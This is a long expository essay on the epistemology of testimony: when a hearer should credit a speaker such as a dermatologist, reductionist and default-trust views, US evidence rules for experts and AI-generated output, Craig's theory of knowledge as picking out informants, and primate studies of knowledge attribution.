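The dermatologists who either read the slide or toss a coin are an example. For them, k is 0.9, π is 0.01 and s is 0.5, so the credit after "malignant" is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.05), or about 0.15. The result is very different if those who cannot read slides do something other than toss a coin. Throughout the table below, the patient starts 90% confident that the dermatologist knows, and 1 mole in 100 is malignant.

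| What dermatologists who do not know do | s | Credit after "malignant" | Credit after "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "malignant" | 1 | 8% | 100% |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 15% | 95% |
| Say "malignant" once in 100 times | 0.01 | 90% | 90% |
| Say "malignant" once in 1,000 times | 0.001 | 99% | 90% |

In the third row, the credit stays at 90% whichever verdict the dermatologist gives, although "malignant" is as surprising there as anywhere else in the table. So an answer counts against a speaker only if people who do not know would give it more often than it is true (s greater than π), not just because it is unlikely to be true. If they would give it less often than it is true, it counts in the speaker's favour. For example, where dermatologists who do not know say "benign" to be safe, the patient has more reason to credit one who says "malignant".

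The first row shows how the formula accounts for a speaker's interests. Suppose 10% of dermatologists call every mole malignant because they want to operate, whether or not they can read the slide. We can count them among those who do not know, since their answers do not depend on the mole. An answer of "malignant" then deserves very little credit, but an answer of "benign" must have come from one of the other dermatologists. Similarly, a novice has more reason to believe a company-sponsored study when it finds that the company's drug does not work.

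The credit a speaker deserves also differs from the chance that the answer is true. In the coin-tossing case, hearing "malignant" sharply lowers the credit the patient gives the dermatologist, but it raises the chance that the mole is malignant from 1% to about 16%. The patient should doubt that this dermatologist knows, but still get another test.

Hume applied similar reasoning to miracles in his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He held that testimony could establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. In the formula, a witness deserves more than 50% credit only if kπ is greater than (1 − k)s. Suppose a witness would know what happened 999 times out of 1,000, and reports an event with a prior chance of one in a million. If witnesses who do not know would report such an event once in 1,000 times, this witness deserves only about 50% credit. Hume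 thought that a miracle, as a breach of a law of nature, had all of past experience against it, and that no testimony had ever been strong enough to establish one.

Other reports of very unlikely events are easy to believe. If a newspaper prints that ticket 483,201 has won a lottery with a million tickets, π is one in a million. But a newspaper that had the wrong number would print 483,201 only about one time in a million, so s is about as small as π, and the improbability of the event doesn't lower the report's credit. There is less reason to expect s to be so small with miracles, since people may report them out of wishful thinking or to win followers.

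The formula's result is only as accurate as the numbers the evaluator puts into it. Suppose the patient has an unusual kind of mole, and 20% of such moles are malignant. With coin-tossers as the alternative, a dermatologist who says "malignant" then deserves 78% credit, but a patient who still believes the figure is 1% will give her only 15%. People who are confident but mistaken about a subject can therefore logically dismiss the experts who would correct them. Even a modest patient will have got the estimate of π from somebody's testimony.

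### Do hearers have enough evidence?

C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that global reductionism requires evidence that nobody could collect. To confirm what Alice said, I may have to ask Bill, and then ask Carly whether Bill can be trusted. If I then ask Alice about Carly, I am reasoning in a circle, and if I ask Donald instead, I need someone to vouch for him. I could avoid relying on other people by checking the facts myself, but I would have to check a great many, on every subject people tell me about. If Coady is right, a global reductionist has to conclude that people are rarely or never justified in believing what others say.

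Goldman replies that even young children may have the evidence. The first statements a child hears are usually about things in plain view, such as a furry cat or a toy under the piano. The child can see the cat and can see that the speaker is looking at it. Goldman cites the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's theory that the mind has an "eye-direction detector", which follows other people's gaze and interprets them as seeing what they look at. People who see something usually know about it, so the child can observe speaker after speaker talking about what they know. The child may then conclude, without asking anyone, that speakers generally do this.

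Goldman does not press this reply very hard. He mentions the objection that babies must already assume that people talk about what they can see, or they could not work out what the words mean. If so, the child has not discovered by observation that speakers talk about what they know. The child's evidence is also about cats and toys, and Fricker's point about mixed topics applies to it as much as to an adult's. Still, a child who learns that people know about a thing when they are well placed to see it has learnt something useful. Bob had the same sort of reason for crediting Alice with knowing whether she would be on time.

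Very young children are a problem for local reductionists too. A three-year-old has not had time to check many of a parent's statements, yet it seems absurd to say that the child should not believe them. In 1995 Fricker accepted that children who are still developing, unlike adults, do not need positive reasons. This exception may be hard to limit to children. An adult who checks a dermatologist's diploma relies on beliefs about universities and medicine, many of which began with what parents and teachers said. If those beliefs are justified only because children need no reasons, the adult's reasons ultimately rest on unchecked testimony, which condition 1 rules out.

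Adults also seem justified in trusting people they know almost nothing about. A traveller newly arrived in a foreign country asks a stranger for directions and hears that the hotel is three blocks away. Several critics think that the traveller is justified in believing this but lacks the evidence that a local reductionist requires. Tim Kenyon replied in 2013 that hearers can draw on the context even when they know very little about the speaker. The traveller might reason from ordinary experience, for instance, that people on a street tend to know what is nearby and that a passer-by gains nothing by sending a tourist the wrong way. But a patient can expect less help from context, because most people have no experience of how often dermatologists misread slides.

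Some philosophers therefore hold that the hearer needs only enough evidence to make trust not irrational, but that the speaker must in fact be reliable. This view makes it easier to explain how the traveller can learn where the hotel is. It is less useful to an evaluator who is still deciding whom to believe, because a reliable dermatologist and an unreliable one may look the same to the patient.

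### Can hearers tell when someone is lying?

Joseph Shieber and Kourken Michaelian have argued against reductionism using findings from social psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these findings suggest that people are not very good at telling when a particular piece of testimony is false. If hearers need positive reasons to believe testimony, and have to get them by watching for signs of falsehood, they have far less justification than we usually suppose. Dan Sperber, and Paul Harris and colleagues, have responded with empirical arguments for the opposite conclusion.

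Even if people are bad at spotting lies, the objection works only against a reductionist who expects hearers to find their reasons in the speaker's manner. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient can recognise 55% of lies and 55% of honest statements by watching the speaker. If the patient starts out 90% sure that a dermatologist is honest, watching her should raise that only to 92% if she seems honest, and lower it only to 88% if she seems to be lying. The original 90% came from something other than her manner, perhaps from knowing that her hospital pays her the same salary whether or not she operates, and that a colleague reviews her slides. A reductionist can accept everything the psychologists found and tell hearers to look into such arrangements instead.

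This reply makes the view harder to apply to ordinary life. Most people who accept a doctor's word have never asked how the hospital pays its staff. A reductionist must say either that these people have enough background evidence without having thought about it, or that many of them are not justified.

### What US courts require of experts and machines

When scientists testify in US courts, judges follow a practice close to reductionism. They do not let a jury hear an expert until someone has given them grounds to think the testimony reliable. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test, from *Frye v. United States*, required that the principle or method behind the testimony had gained "general acceptance" in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court recommended that judges weigh four criteria, none of them necessary or sufficient. General acceptance was still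 one, and another was whether the evidence had been peer reviewed and published. Goldman points out that both rely on the opinions of other experts.

The courts' practice does not prove that reductionists are right about everyday trust. Goldman explains that judges screen scientific evidence because any expert testimony is likely to influence jurors. A judge could have that reason for caution even if people were generally entitled to believe what they hear. Courts also let ordinary eyewitnesses testify without first requiring proof that they are reliable, and rely on cross-examination to expose mistakes and lies.

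Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the reliability requirements for expert testimony, including testimony from an expert who uses an AI system to reach a conclusion. But it does not clearly apply when someone offers the system's output without an expert. For example, a witness might run a facial recognition system and present the match with no idea how the system works. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes this gap and his committee's attempt to close it. The committee, which he chairs, drafts changes to the rules.

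The committee proposed a new Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. If the evidence would count as expert testimony if it came from a human, the party would have to meet the same standards as for a human expert. The evidence must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, in the National Law Review, gives the committee's example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a physician missed a diagnosis. Without such a rule, the patient could put the report directly before the jury and avoid the questions that a human specialist would have to answer.

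The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists two hearings and more than 70 written comments. The American Association for Justice warned that the rule could cover evidence that courts already routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that only wealthy litigants could afford the technical experts. Some thought it was too early for any rule, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

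On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to move the proposal forward for now, but it revised the text to refer to "artificial intelligence" rather than machine-generated evidence and to require advance notice to the other side. Under the revised draft, the party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate.

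Under the draft note to the revised rule, a court should consider whether the training data represented the people in the case, whether anyone validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer examined it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained and that its error rate is low. So a court could have good reasons to rely on the system even if nobody can explain its result, much as Goldman argued for novices and experts. All of these criteria concern the system's competence. The committee thinks the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them, probably does not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and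 nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin wants to use the hearsay rule anyway, by extending the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. Solum (2026) reproduces the abstract of Bellin's forthcoming article in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Bellin notes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Under his proposal, courts could still admit some AI statements, since the hearsay rules already separate the second-hand statements that a jury should hear from those it should not.

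Rule 707 now looks unlikely to take effect soon, if ever. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee consulted outside experts in Boston on October 15. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By November 3, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's whole project on AI rules, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

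## The view that speakers deserve credit by default

Non-reductionists think that most people who accept a doctor's word are justified, even if they have never looked for evidence about the doctor. On this view, a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless they have an unanswered defeater, such as evidence that the statement is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a presumptive right. A traveller who is told that the hotel is three blocks away has this right, and so does a patient who is told that a growth is benign.

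The default right is a right to accept an answer, but accepting it also involves crediting the speaker with knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* quotes Elizabeth Fricker's remark that a hearer who believes something on a speaker's say-so is committed to the speaker's knowing it. So if the patient may accept "benign" by default, the patient may also, by default, credit the dermatologist with knowing it.

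### Reid on natural trust

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary and critic of Hume, defended this kind of trust in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764). He thought people have two natural tendencies that suit each other. They tend to say what they believe, which he called the principle of veracity, and they tend to believe what others say, which he called the principle of credulity.

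Reid's evidence for the principle of credulity was that small children believe nearly everything they are told and become more careful with experience. If people learned to trust others by checking what they said, small children would trust least, and trust would grow with experience. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* restates the tendency to believe others as a rule, "Accept others' assertions", which people learn to override. People may learn different exceptions, so two people may respond differently to the same statement.

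This explains how trust begins, but a natural tendency could still be a bad one. James Van Cleve, a reductionist, accepts that children believe almost everything and says these beliefs are justified only in a practical sense. Reid needed a further argument, and he drew one from the way people rely on their other faculties. Anyone who tries to show by experience that eyesight is reliable has to use the senses to do it. Descartes tried instead to prove by reasoning that a good God would not give people faculties that deceive them, but this required him to trust his reasoning. Reid asked why reasoning should be the only faculty that people may trust without proof.

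Robert Audi points out that people can often test testimony by other means, but cannot test perception without using perception. Someone who hears that there is beer in the fridge can open the fridge. Peter Graham answers that people also check perception against testimony, as when someone who sees something very strange asks bystanders whether they see it too. Graham's answer shows that testimony is not always subordinate to perception, but it doesn't remove the difference Audi noticed. Reid himself allowed that we rely on a person's authority when we believe what they tell us, but not when we believe our eyes.

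### Coady on learning a language

C. A. J. Coady argued that no hearer could collect the evidence global reductionists ask for. He also gave a positive reason to trust testimony, which he adapted from Donald Davidson's work on how one could interpret a wholly unknown language. Suppose explorers meet Martians and want to work out what their sounds mean. The explorers must notice what is happening when the Martians make each sound. If the Martians make one sound whenever it rains, the explorers can guess that it means rain. But this works only if the Martians usually say it is raining when it is. If their statements had no regular connection with the facts, nobody could learn what they meant, and so nobody could learn anything from them. Coady concluded that testimony must be largely true if it is to exist at all.

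Graham objected in 2000 that speakers could understand one another and still be wrong most of the time. He imagined a community of honest people whose perception or memory fails them, so that most of their beliefs about anything beyond their immediate surroundings are false. They could learn each other's words by talking about things in plain view, then use those words to pass on mistakes about everything else. The objection matters to the patient because a diagnosis goes far beyond what the patient and the dermatologist can both see. They may have learned "mole" from the same sort of examples, but that doesn't assure the patient that the dermatologist can tell which moles are malignant.

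Tomoji Shogenji used Coady's argument to defend reductionism. Before a child can understand testimony, the child must have matched many words with things by observation. If Coady is right, those observations are evidence that speakers generally tell the truth. The child therefore has positive reasons to trust testimony, although these reasons are general and do not distinguish one dermatologist from another.

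### Burge on reason and truth

Tyler Burge tried to derive the default from the nature of reason itself. His Acceptance Principle (1993) is that people are entitled to accept what someone presents to them as true, if they understand it and have no stronger reasons against it. By an entitlement he means a right to hold a belief that the believer need not be able to explain. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs Burge's argument for the principle:

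1. An intelligible statement is a sign that it comes from a rational source, because only a being that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons can make one.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because such a being has capacities for perceiving, remembering and reasoning that normally give it true beliefs, and it would not make statements on matters where it is not competent.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.

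Each sign can mislead, so the principle allows for stronger reasons against the statement. Burge holds that the argument does not depend on experience, because neither premise relies on observations of how often speakers are right. Hearers do have to hear the statement, but he compares this to reading a mathematical proof. A reader has to see the page, but its appearance does not help justify belief in the theorem. The argument would apply to a rational Martian as much as to a human, and Burge later discussed proofs produced by computers.

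One difficulty is that rational people sometimes lie. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anybody's interests. Someone who lies for gain may be acting rationally on the whole, but sets one function of their reason against another. Unless hearers have some sign that special interests are influencing the speaker, they may presume that the functions of the speaker's reason are working together, and that the speaker is therefore sincere.

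Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that Burge has derived it from reason alone. He points out that something can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's danger-detector has the function of detecting danger even if most of its alarms are false. Burge's argument also needs perception to be necessarily reliable, because much of what people report is something they saw or heard. Burge once thought that it was, under normal conditions, but had given up this claim by 2003.

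Graham's most damaging doubt is about whether speakers are sincere. He agrees that reason has the function of giving the reasoner true beliefs, whatever her interests are, but this does not show that its function is also to give them to other people. Belief should follow the evidence, but making a statement is an action, and people choose actions partly for practical reasons. A dermatologist who wants to sell an operation can conclude from the slide that the mole is benign and then tell the patient it is malignant. She has wronged the patient, but it is hard to find a flaw in her reasoning.

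Even if Burge is right, his entitlement does not help a patient detect an impostor. Graham explains that it requires the hearer's capacities to be working properly and to be reliable in normal conditions, but does not require present conditions to be normal. So a patient who consults a convincing impostor, and has no reason for suspicion, is still entitled to believe him.

### Defeaters and monitoring

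Non-reductionists answer the charge of gullibility by pointing out that defeaters limit the right to believe. Epistemologists commonly distinguish three kinds of defeater:

- *Doxastic defeaters* are beliefs the hearer already has. The patient may believe, for example, that the clinic often mixes up its slides.
- *Normative defeaters* are beliefs the hearer ought to have. The clinic may have written to warn the patient about its slides, and the patient may have thrown the letter away unread.
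- *Factual defeaters* are facts that undermine the belief even though the hearer could not be expected to know them. By luck, the patient may have chosen the only real dermatologist in a town full of impostors. Some philosophers deny that facts like this prevent the patient from knowing.

Fricker thinks that hearers must also monitor a speaker for signs of untrustworthiness, and that defenders of a default right cannot require this. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson (2005) reply that non-reductionists can require hearers to be sensitive to such signs, meaning that hearers would notice any that were present. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the two sides may now be arguing mainly about whether the resulting view should still be called "non-reductionism".

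The two positions come close together when monitoring works well. If a hearer would almost certainly notice a bad speaker, noticing nothing wrong is good evidence about the speaker, which is what reductionists wanted. It is very weak evidence when monitoring works badly. Monitoring protects patients least against mistakes that only an expert could recognise. A patient can notice that a dermatologist is drunk, contradicts herself or has not looked at the slide, but not that she has mistaken one kind of cell for another.

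Critics also ask why evidence against a speaker should matter if evidence in the speaker's favour does not. Laurence BonJour raised this problem with the example of a man who is reliably clairvoyant. If the man had strong evidence that his clairvoyance was unreliable, he would not be justified in using it. BonJour thinks he is also unjustified if he has no evidence either way, and a critic can say the same of a hearer who knows nothing about a speaker. Christopher Green answers with the law of fraud. US courts do not let people recover their losses if they ignored evidence that they were being deceived, but they do if people merely lacked a reason to think the other party honest. This shows that the distinction is workable. But courts may protect trusting people to deter swindlers, which would be no reason to think that trusting people usually end up with the truth.

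Young children make defeaters a problem for both sides. Jennifer Lackey argues that if small children cannot appreciate reasons for trusting a speaker, they cannot appreciate reasons for distrusting one either. Goldberg answers that parents screen testimony for them, by keeping unreliable speakers away and correcting what those speakers say. Medical licensing similarly protects adult patients, but that protection depends on how well the licensing board does its job.

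### Assurance as a reason to believe

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think that both sides have overlooked what a speaker does in *telling* someone something. When the dermatologist tells the patient that the mole is benign, she takes responsibility for its being so and asks the patient to trust her. In Hinchman's words, speakers are "inviting them to believe you, not merely what you say". This is the assurance view. On Hinchman's definition, a speaker who tells a hearer that p intends three things, and the hearer recognises these intentions:

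1. The hearer is to gain a reason to believe that p.
2. The hearer is to recognise that the speaker intends this.
3. The hearer is to gain the reason directly through recognising it.

Defenders of the view say that a speaker's assurance gives a reason for belief that differs in kind from evidence. A fingerprint in a shop is evidence that someone was there, whether or not they meant to leave it. An assurance counts in favour of a statement only because the speaker means it to, and nobody can give one by accident. Because telling requires such intentions, philosophers dispute whether a machine can tell people things.

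Lackey objects with the case of an eavesdropper, Evelyn, who overhears your friend tell you that the ice-cream shop is open. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and judges what people say just as well. Your friend has assured only you, yet Evelyn seems to have as much reason as you to believe that the shop is open. Nick Leonard adds that Hinchman's definition requires too much of hearers. Most children cannot think about other people's thoughts about thoughts until they are five or six, but they learn from their parents long before that.

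Unreliable speakers create another difficulty. An impostor who believes his own diagnoses can sincerely take responsibility for saying "benign" and meet every condition in Hinchman's definition. If assurance were enough, his patient would have as good a reason to believe him as the patient of a competent dermatologist has to believe her doctor. A defender can reply that an assurance gives a reason only if the speaker can make good on it, just as a guarantee is worth something only if the guarantor can pay. The impostor's assurance would then only appear to give his patient a reason. This reply rescues the view by making the speaker's reliability part of what justifies the belief, so an evaluator judging an assurance has to ask about reliability again.

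Goldberg accepts that a speaker can take on responsibility for the truth, but thinks the hearer still has some responsibility. Clients rely on their lawyers to know the law, but they still have to choose a lawyer with care. Similarly, the patient can rely on the dermatologist to read the slide, but not on just anyone who offers.

### Must the speaker know?

Many philosophers, including Burge, think that testimony passes on knowledge but cannot create it. On this transmission view, a hearer can come to know that p from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows that p. Its defenders compare testimony with memory. Just as I cannot come to know a date by remembering it if I never knew it, I cannot come to know it by taking your word if you don't know it.

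Lackey's best-known counterexample is a creationist teacher, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Stella. Stella has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. She still tells her fourth-grade pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, because the school board requires her to teach it, and they believe her. Stella does not know this, since knowing something requires believing it. But she reliably passes on what the textbooks say, and Lackey thinks her pupils come to know that the statement is true.

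Transmission theorists have two plausible replies. Audi denies that the pupils know, because they are taking the word of someone who will deceive them when her job requires it, and he doubts that knowledge can have such an origin. The other reply is that the pupils do know, but the school board is the real testifier and Stella only relays its message. The board knows the theory, so knowledge still passes from someone who has it. Lackey defends her verdict by arguing that Stella does nothing improper in making the statement, because her lessons are reliable, so the pupils do nothing improper in believing it.

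If Audi is right, much depends on what Stella would do under a different school board. She would teach creationism if the board required it, so her pupils are safe from error only as long as the board is right. The reply about the board has a similar result, because it also makes the pupils depend on the board. An evaluator who knew all about Stella could therefore accept her lesson without crediting her with knowledge or believing that she is sincere. Knowledge and sincerity are together enough to ensure that a statement is true, but a reliable arrangement behind the speaker can take their place.

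Lackey also argues that a speaker's knowledge is not always enough for the hearer to know. In her example, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin knows he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn, who believes him. Lackey concludes that Quinn does not know that Kevin is moving, because he would have ignored any reason to doubt Kevin, even massive evidence that Kevin was lying.

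Some philosophers who accept transmission also think that the speaker's own evidence justifies the hearer's belief. On this view, if a mathematician tells me a theorem she has proved, her proof justifies my belief even though I have never seen it. Leonard objects with a case of two detectives investigating a theft. One has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and the other that Seth did it alone. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing this, but if you had taken over all their evidence, you would have strong evidence against two different people, which would not clearly support there being only one thief.

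### The alien diary and Lackey's combined view

In another of Lackey's cases, the hearer knows nothing about the source. On your way home you see aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be a diary in English, and it reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no evidence that the report is false or that the aliens are unreliable. But you also have no reason to think that the marks mean what they would mean in English, or to rule out that the aliens write diaries as jokes. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe the report, so the absence of defeaters cannot be enough to justify belief.

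Some defenders of the default disagree and say that you may believe the diary. Green compares the case to perception. Suppose you find yourself in a strange place, looking at what seems to be a view through a window, with no evidence that it is a window rather than a screen showing something tiny and far away. If you may still believe your eyes, he argues, you may believe the diary. The comparison is less helpful than he hopes, because a person who had no idea what kind of place this was might do well to doubt the window too.

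The case is harder for Burge than for Reid. Burge's principle covers every rational source, so it covers the aliens as long as you understand them. Reid relied on human nature, so he could say that people have no natural right to trust creatures with a different nature. Alvin Plantinga similarly holds that testimony counts as evidence only because human beings are designed to trust one another in surroundings where people mostly tell the truth.

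Lackey defends a compromise in which the hearer and the speaker must both contribute. The speaker must in fact be reliable, but the hearer needs only enough evidence to make trust *not irrational*. Someone who trusts the diary doesn't meet the hearer's condition, but the traveller does, thanks to everyday experience of strangers. An example from Goldberg shows why the speaker's contribution matters. Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable, and he tells her that Barney was at a conference all day. In one version Fred knows this, and in the other he has made it up for his own purposes, for the first time in his life, and it happens to be true. Wilma has the same reasons to believe him in both versions, but she seems to learn where Barney was only in the first.

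This combination fits the patient's situation quite well. A diploma on the wall and a busy waiting room may be enough to keep the patient's trust from being irrational, and the dermatologist's skill would supply the rest of the justification. But a 2015 case from David Barnett is awkward for any view on which a hearer's justification depends partly on the speaker. Rebecca tells you that traffic is bad on one road, and Umar tells you that another road is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but you have no reason to trust one over the other. It seems odd that you would be justified in believing her but not him.

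### Two experts who contradict each other

Rebecca and Umar were talking about different roads, so you could believe them both. But a patient cannot believe two dermatologists if one says that a mole is malignant and the other says that it is benign. Goldman points out that principles like Burge's are then "of no help whatever", because they give the patient an initial right to believe each dermatologist, and each verdict is a reason against the other. The patient also cannot choose by appealing to the evidence that justifies the better dermatologist's belief, because the patient does not have that evidence.

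The default favors neither dermatologist, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose it allows the patient to start out 90% confident that each dermatologist can read the slide, independently of whether the other can. Suppose also that a dermatologist who cannot read it tosses a coin, and that the patient, who has no idea how common malignant moles are, treats both verdicts as equally likely. If the two disagree, they cannot both know, and the patient should be about 47% confident that the first knows, 47% that the second does, and 5% that neither does. A more generous default would raise the two 47% figures equally, so it would not help the patient choose between the dermatologists.

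The default would have allowed a patient who saw only the first dermatologist to believe "malignant" and have the operation, and a patient who saw only the second to believe "benign" and go home. A non-reductionist can accept this, since new evidence often removes a justification that was good before. But it means that a patient who relies on the default alone can keep a justified belief by not asking for a second opinion. To decide between the two verdicts, the patient needs evidence about the dermatologists or the mole, which is the kind of evidence reductionists wanted from the start.

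## The view that the idea of knowledge exists to pick out informants

A patient who hears "malignant" from one dermatologist and "benign" from another needs a way to tell which of them knows. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig argued that people have the idea of knowledge because they constantly face problems like this. Everyone needs true answers that they cannot get for themselves, and Craig's hypothesis is that the idea of knowledge serves to pick out good informants, the people who can supply those answers.

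Philosophers usually test a definition of knowledge on stories like the one about the swapped slides, in which the reader knows all the facts and judges whether a character knows them too. Craig starts instead with someone who lacks the answer, so on his account an evaluator who cannot check the facts is the normal case.

### Good informants and how to spot them

Craig imagines a small community of people who talk mainly face to face, cooperate, and differ in their skills. He calls their situation the epistemic state of nature. An inquirer needs some information, and an informant offers it. As Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, explain, Craig asks what inquirers would want from a concept for sorting good informants from bad ones. A good informant on whether p would typically:

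1. be as likely to be right about p as the inquirer's current needs require;
2. be honest;
3. be able to make the inquirer believe that p;
4. be accessible to the inquirer here and now;
5. be understandable to the inquirer;
6. be someone the inquirer can detect to be a good informant on p.

Craig does not offer these six as a definition, since people also use the concept of knowledge when some of them are missing. The first depends on what the inquirer wants the answer for. Someone looking for berries can rely on a less accurate informant than someone about to eat a strange mushroom.

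The sixth requires what Craig calls an indicator property. This is a property that the inquirer can detect and that goes closely, and in a lawlike way, with being right about p. His example is being at the top of a tree, when the question is whether a tiger is approaching the village. An inquirer could use it as follows:

1. A woman on the ground cannot see beyond the huts, so she cannot tell whether a tiger is coming.
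2. She can see that a boy is at the top of a tree.
3. She knows from experience that people up there can see the land around the village, and that people who can see it notice tigers.
4. So she credits the boy with knowing whether a tiger is coming, before he has said anything.
5. He shouts that one is. She thinks he is honest, so she believes him.

She never compares the boy's answer with the tiger. The connection in step 3 has to be lawlike because a coincidence cannot be relied on to hold in the next case. If the last three correct warnings happened to come from people in red scarves, she would have no reason to trust the next person in a red scarf.

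An inquirer often needs several indicator properties at once, for example when judging whether someone knows medicine. Goldman lists kinds of evidence that novices can use, including credentials and track records, and most of these are places to look for indicator properties.

### From good informants to knowledge

Craig calls the villagers' concept protoknowledge. It is narrower than the modern idea of knowledge, because villagers apply it only to other people, and only when they want to be told something. It also does not exclude luck. Craig explains how the modern idea could develop from it through a process he calls objectivisation:

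- When someone asks "who knows whether p?", people look for the indicator properties in themselves and begin to say "I know".
- People recommend informants to others whose needs differ from their own. A person who recommends a guide to every kind of traveller has to find one reliable enough for the most demanding. Such a traveller would not accept a guide who had merely been lucky so far.
- Inquirers begin to treat a recommendation as an indicator property in its own right, even when they can detect none of the original ones.
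- People acting as a group stop minding whether they can each get the information, as long as some member has it. A ship's crew may be content that the navigator knows the course.

Craig's story is a simplified model, not a claim that a tribe once went through these stages. He thinks every community still contains situations like the state of nature, such as when a tourist asks a stranger the way to a hotel. The test of the model is whether it explains how people now use the word "know". Kusch and McKenna credit it with explaining, among other things, why people require more evidence in some contexts than in others. It may also explain Radford's hesitant student, since an inquirer who wants the date of Elizabeth I's death can use the student's answer even if the student thinks he is guessing.

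If Craig is right, it would be odd for only doctors to be able to recognise doctors, because a concept of knowledge that people could apply only when they already had the answer would be useless to inquirers. But his account does not show that inquirers can recognise experts in every field. People may have learned to use the concept where it works well, such as in judging who knows about tigers or berries, and then applied it to dermatologists, whom they are much worse at judging.

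### Representing someone as knowing more than oneself

Psychologists have made a similar proposal about the human mind. Research on how people understand other minds has mostly concerned belief, especially false belief. In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues argue that the capacity to represent what others know is more basic than the capacity to represent what they believe. This capacity includes what they call egocentric ignorance, representing someone as knowing something you do not know yourself, as in the example of the tall man at the wall.

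Phillips and colleagues argue that the capacity to represent knowledge exists for learning from others, because you can recognise that someone knows something without knowing it yourself. Suppose that a ball is in one of two boxes and you don't know which. If you learn that a friend knows, you still cannot predict which box she will open, but you can ask her. If the capacity existed for predicting behaviour, it would be strangely limited, because people also act on false beliefs, which nobody can represent as knowledge. Phillips and colleagues cite Craig for the idea that representing knowledge is well suited to learning about the world.

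Some of the evidence that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief comes from reaction times and child development. Adults decide faster whether a character "knows" something than whether the character "thinks" it, in both English and French. Children usually pass spoken tests about knowledge at three, and tests about false belief at four or later. These results bear on which capacity comes first, but they are only indirect evidence about what the capacity to attribute knowledge is for. A better test of that is whether animals and children use it to learn things.

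### Experiments in which the subject already has the answer

In *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) had chimpanzees compete for food. An experimenter hid a piece of food under each of two cups out of three. The subject saw both pieces being hidden, but the competitor saw only one. They then took turns choosing a cup, and neither could see the other's first choice. If the competitor chose first, it had probably taken the piece it had seen, so the subject should choose the other. If the subject chose first, both pieces were still there.

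Ten chimpanzees took part. Leaving out trials in which they chose the cup that had never held food, the published counts show that they went for the piece the competitor had not seen in 62 of 105 trials (59%) when they chose second and 57 of 115 (50%) when they chose first. The difference is small but statistically significant. For twelve six-year-old children, the figures were 76% and 40%. The chimpanzees favored the unseen piece only when they chose second, so the result cannot be explained by the experimenters' worry that they might simply avoid any food a rival has looked at.

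A second study tested false belief. While both animals watched, the experimenter put a good piece of food under one of three cups, then picked the food up and either put it back or moved it to another cup. Sometimes a screen kept the competitor from seeing this last step. The competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight. The subject could then try for the good piece or take a poorer one that was certain to be there.

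The eight chimpanzees tried for the good piece of food more often when the competitor had missed the last step. It made no difference whether the food had been moved to another cup or only lifted, even though a competitor who missed a move would look under the wrong cup and one who missed only a lift would still look under the right one. Six-year-olds took account of this difference. Three-year-olds ignored what the competitor had seen, although children of that age usually pass simpler tests about knowledge.

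Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019) found something similar in monkeys. *Actual Knowledge*, the reply by Phillips and colleagues to their critics, describes the design. Monkeys watched a person see a piece of fruit go into one of two containers. A screen then blocked the person's view. In half the conditions the fruit came out of the container and went back in, and in the other half the container moved off the fruit and back over it. Everything ended up where the person had last seen it. The experimenters measured how long the monkeys looked when the person reached for the fruit, since monkeys look longer at what they do not expect.

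When only the container had moved, the monkeys expected the person to reach for the right place. When the fruit had moved, they did not expect this, even though the person's belief about where it was would still have been true. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the monkeys were representing knowledge, because they stopped making the prediction once the person was right only by coincidence. But a monkey with no grasp of coincidence could behave the same way if it stopped expecting anything of a person who had missed a movement of the food.

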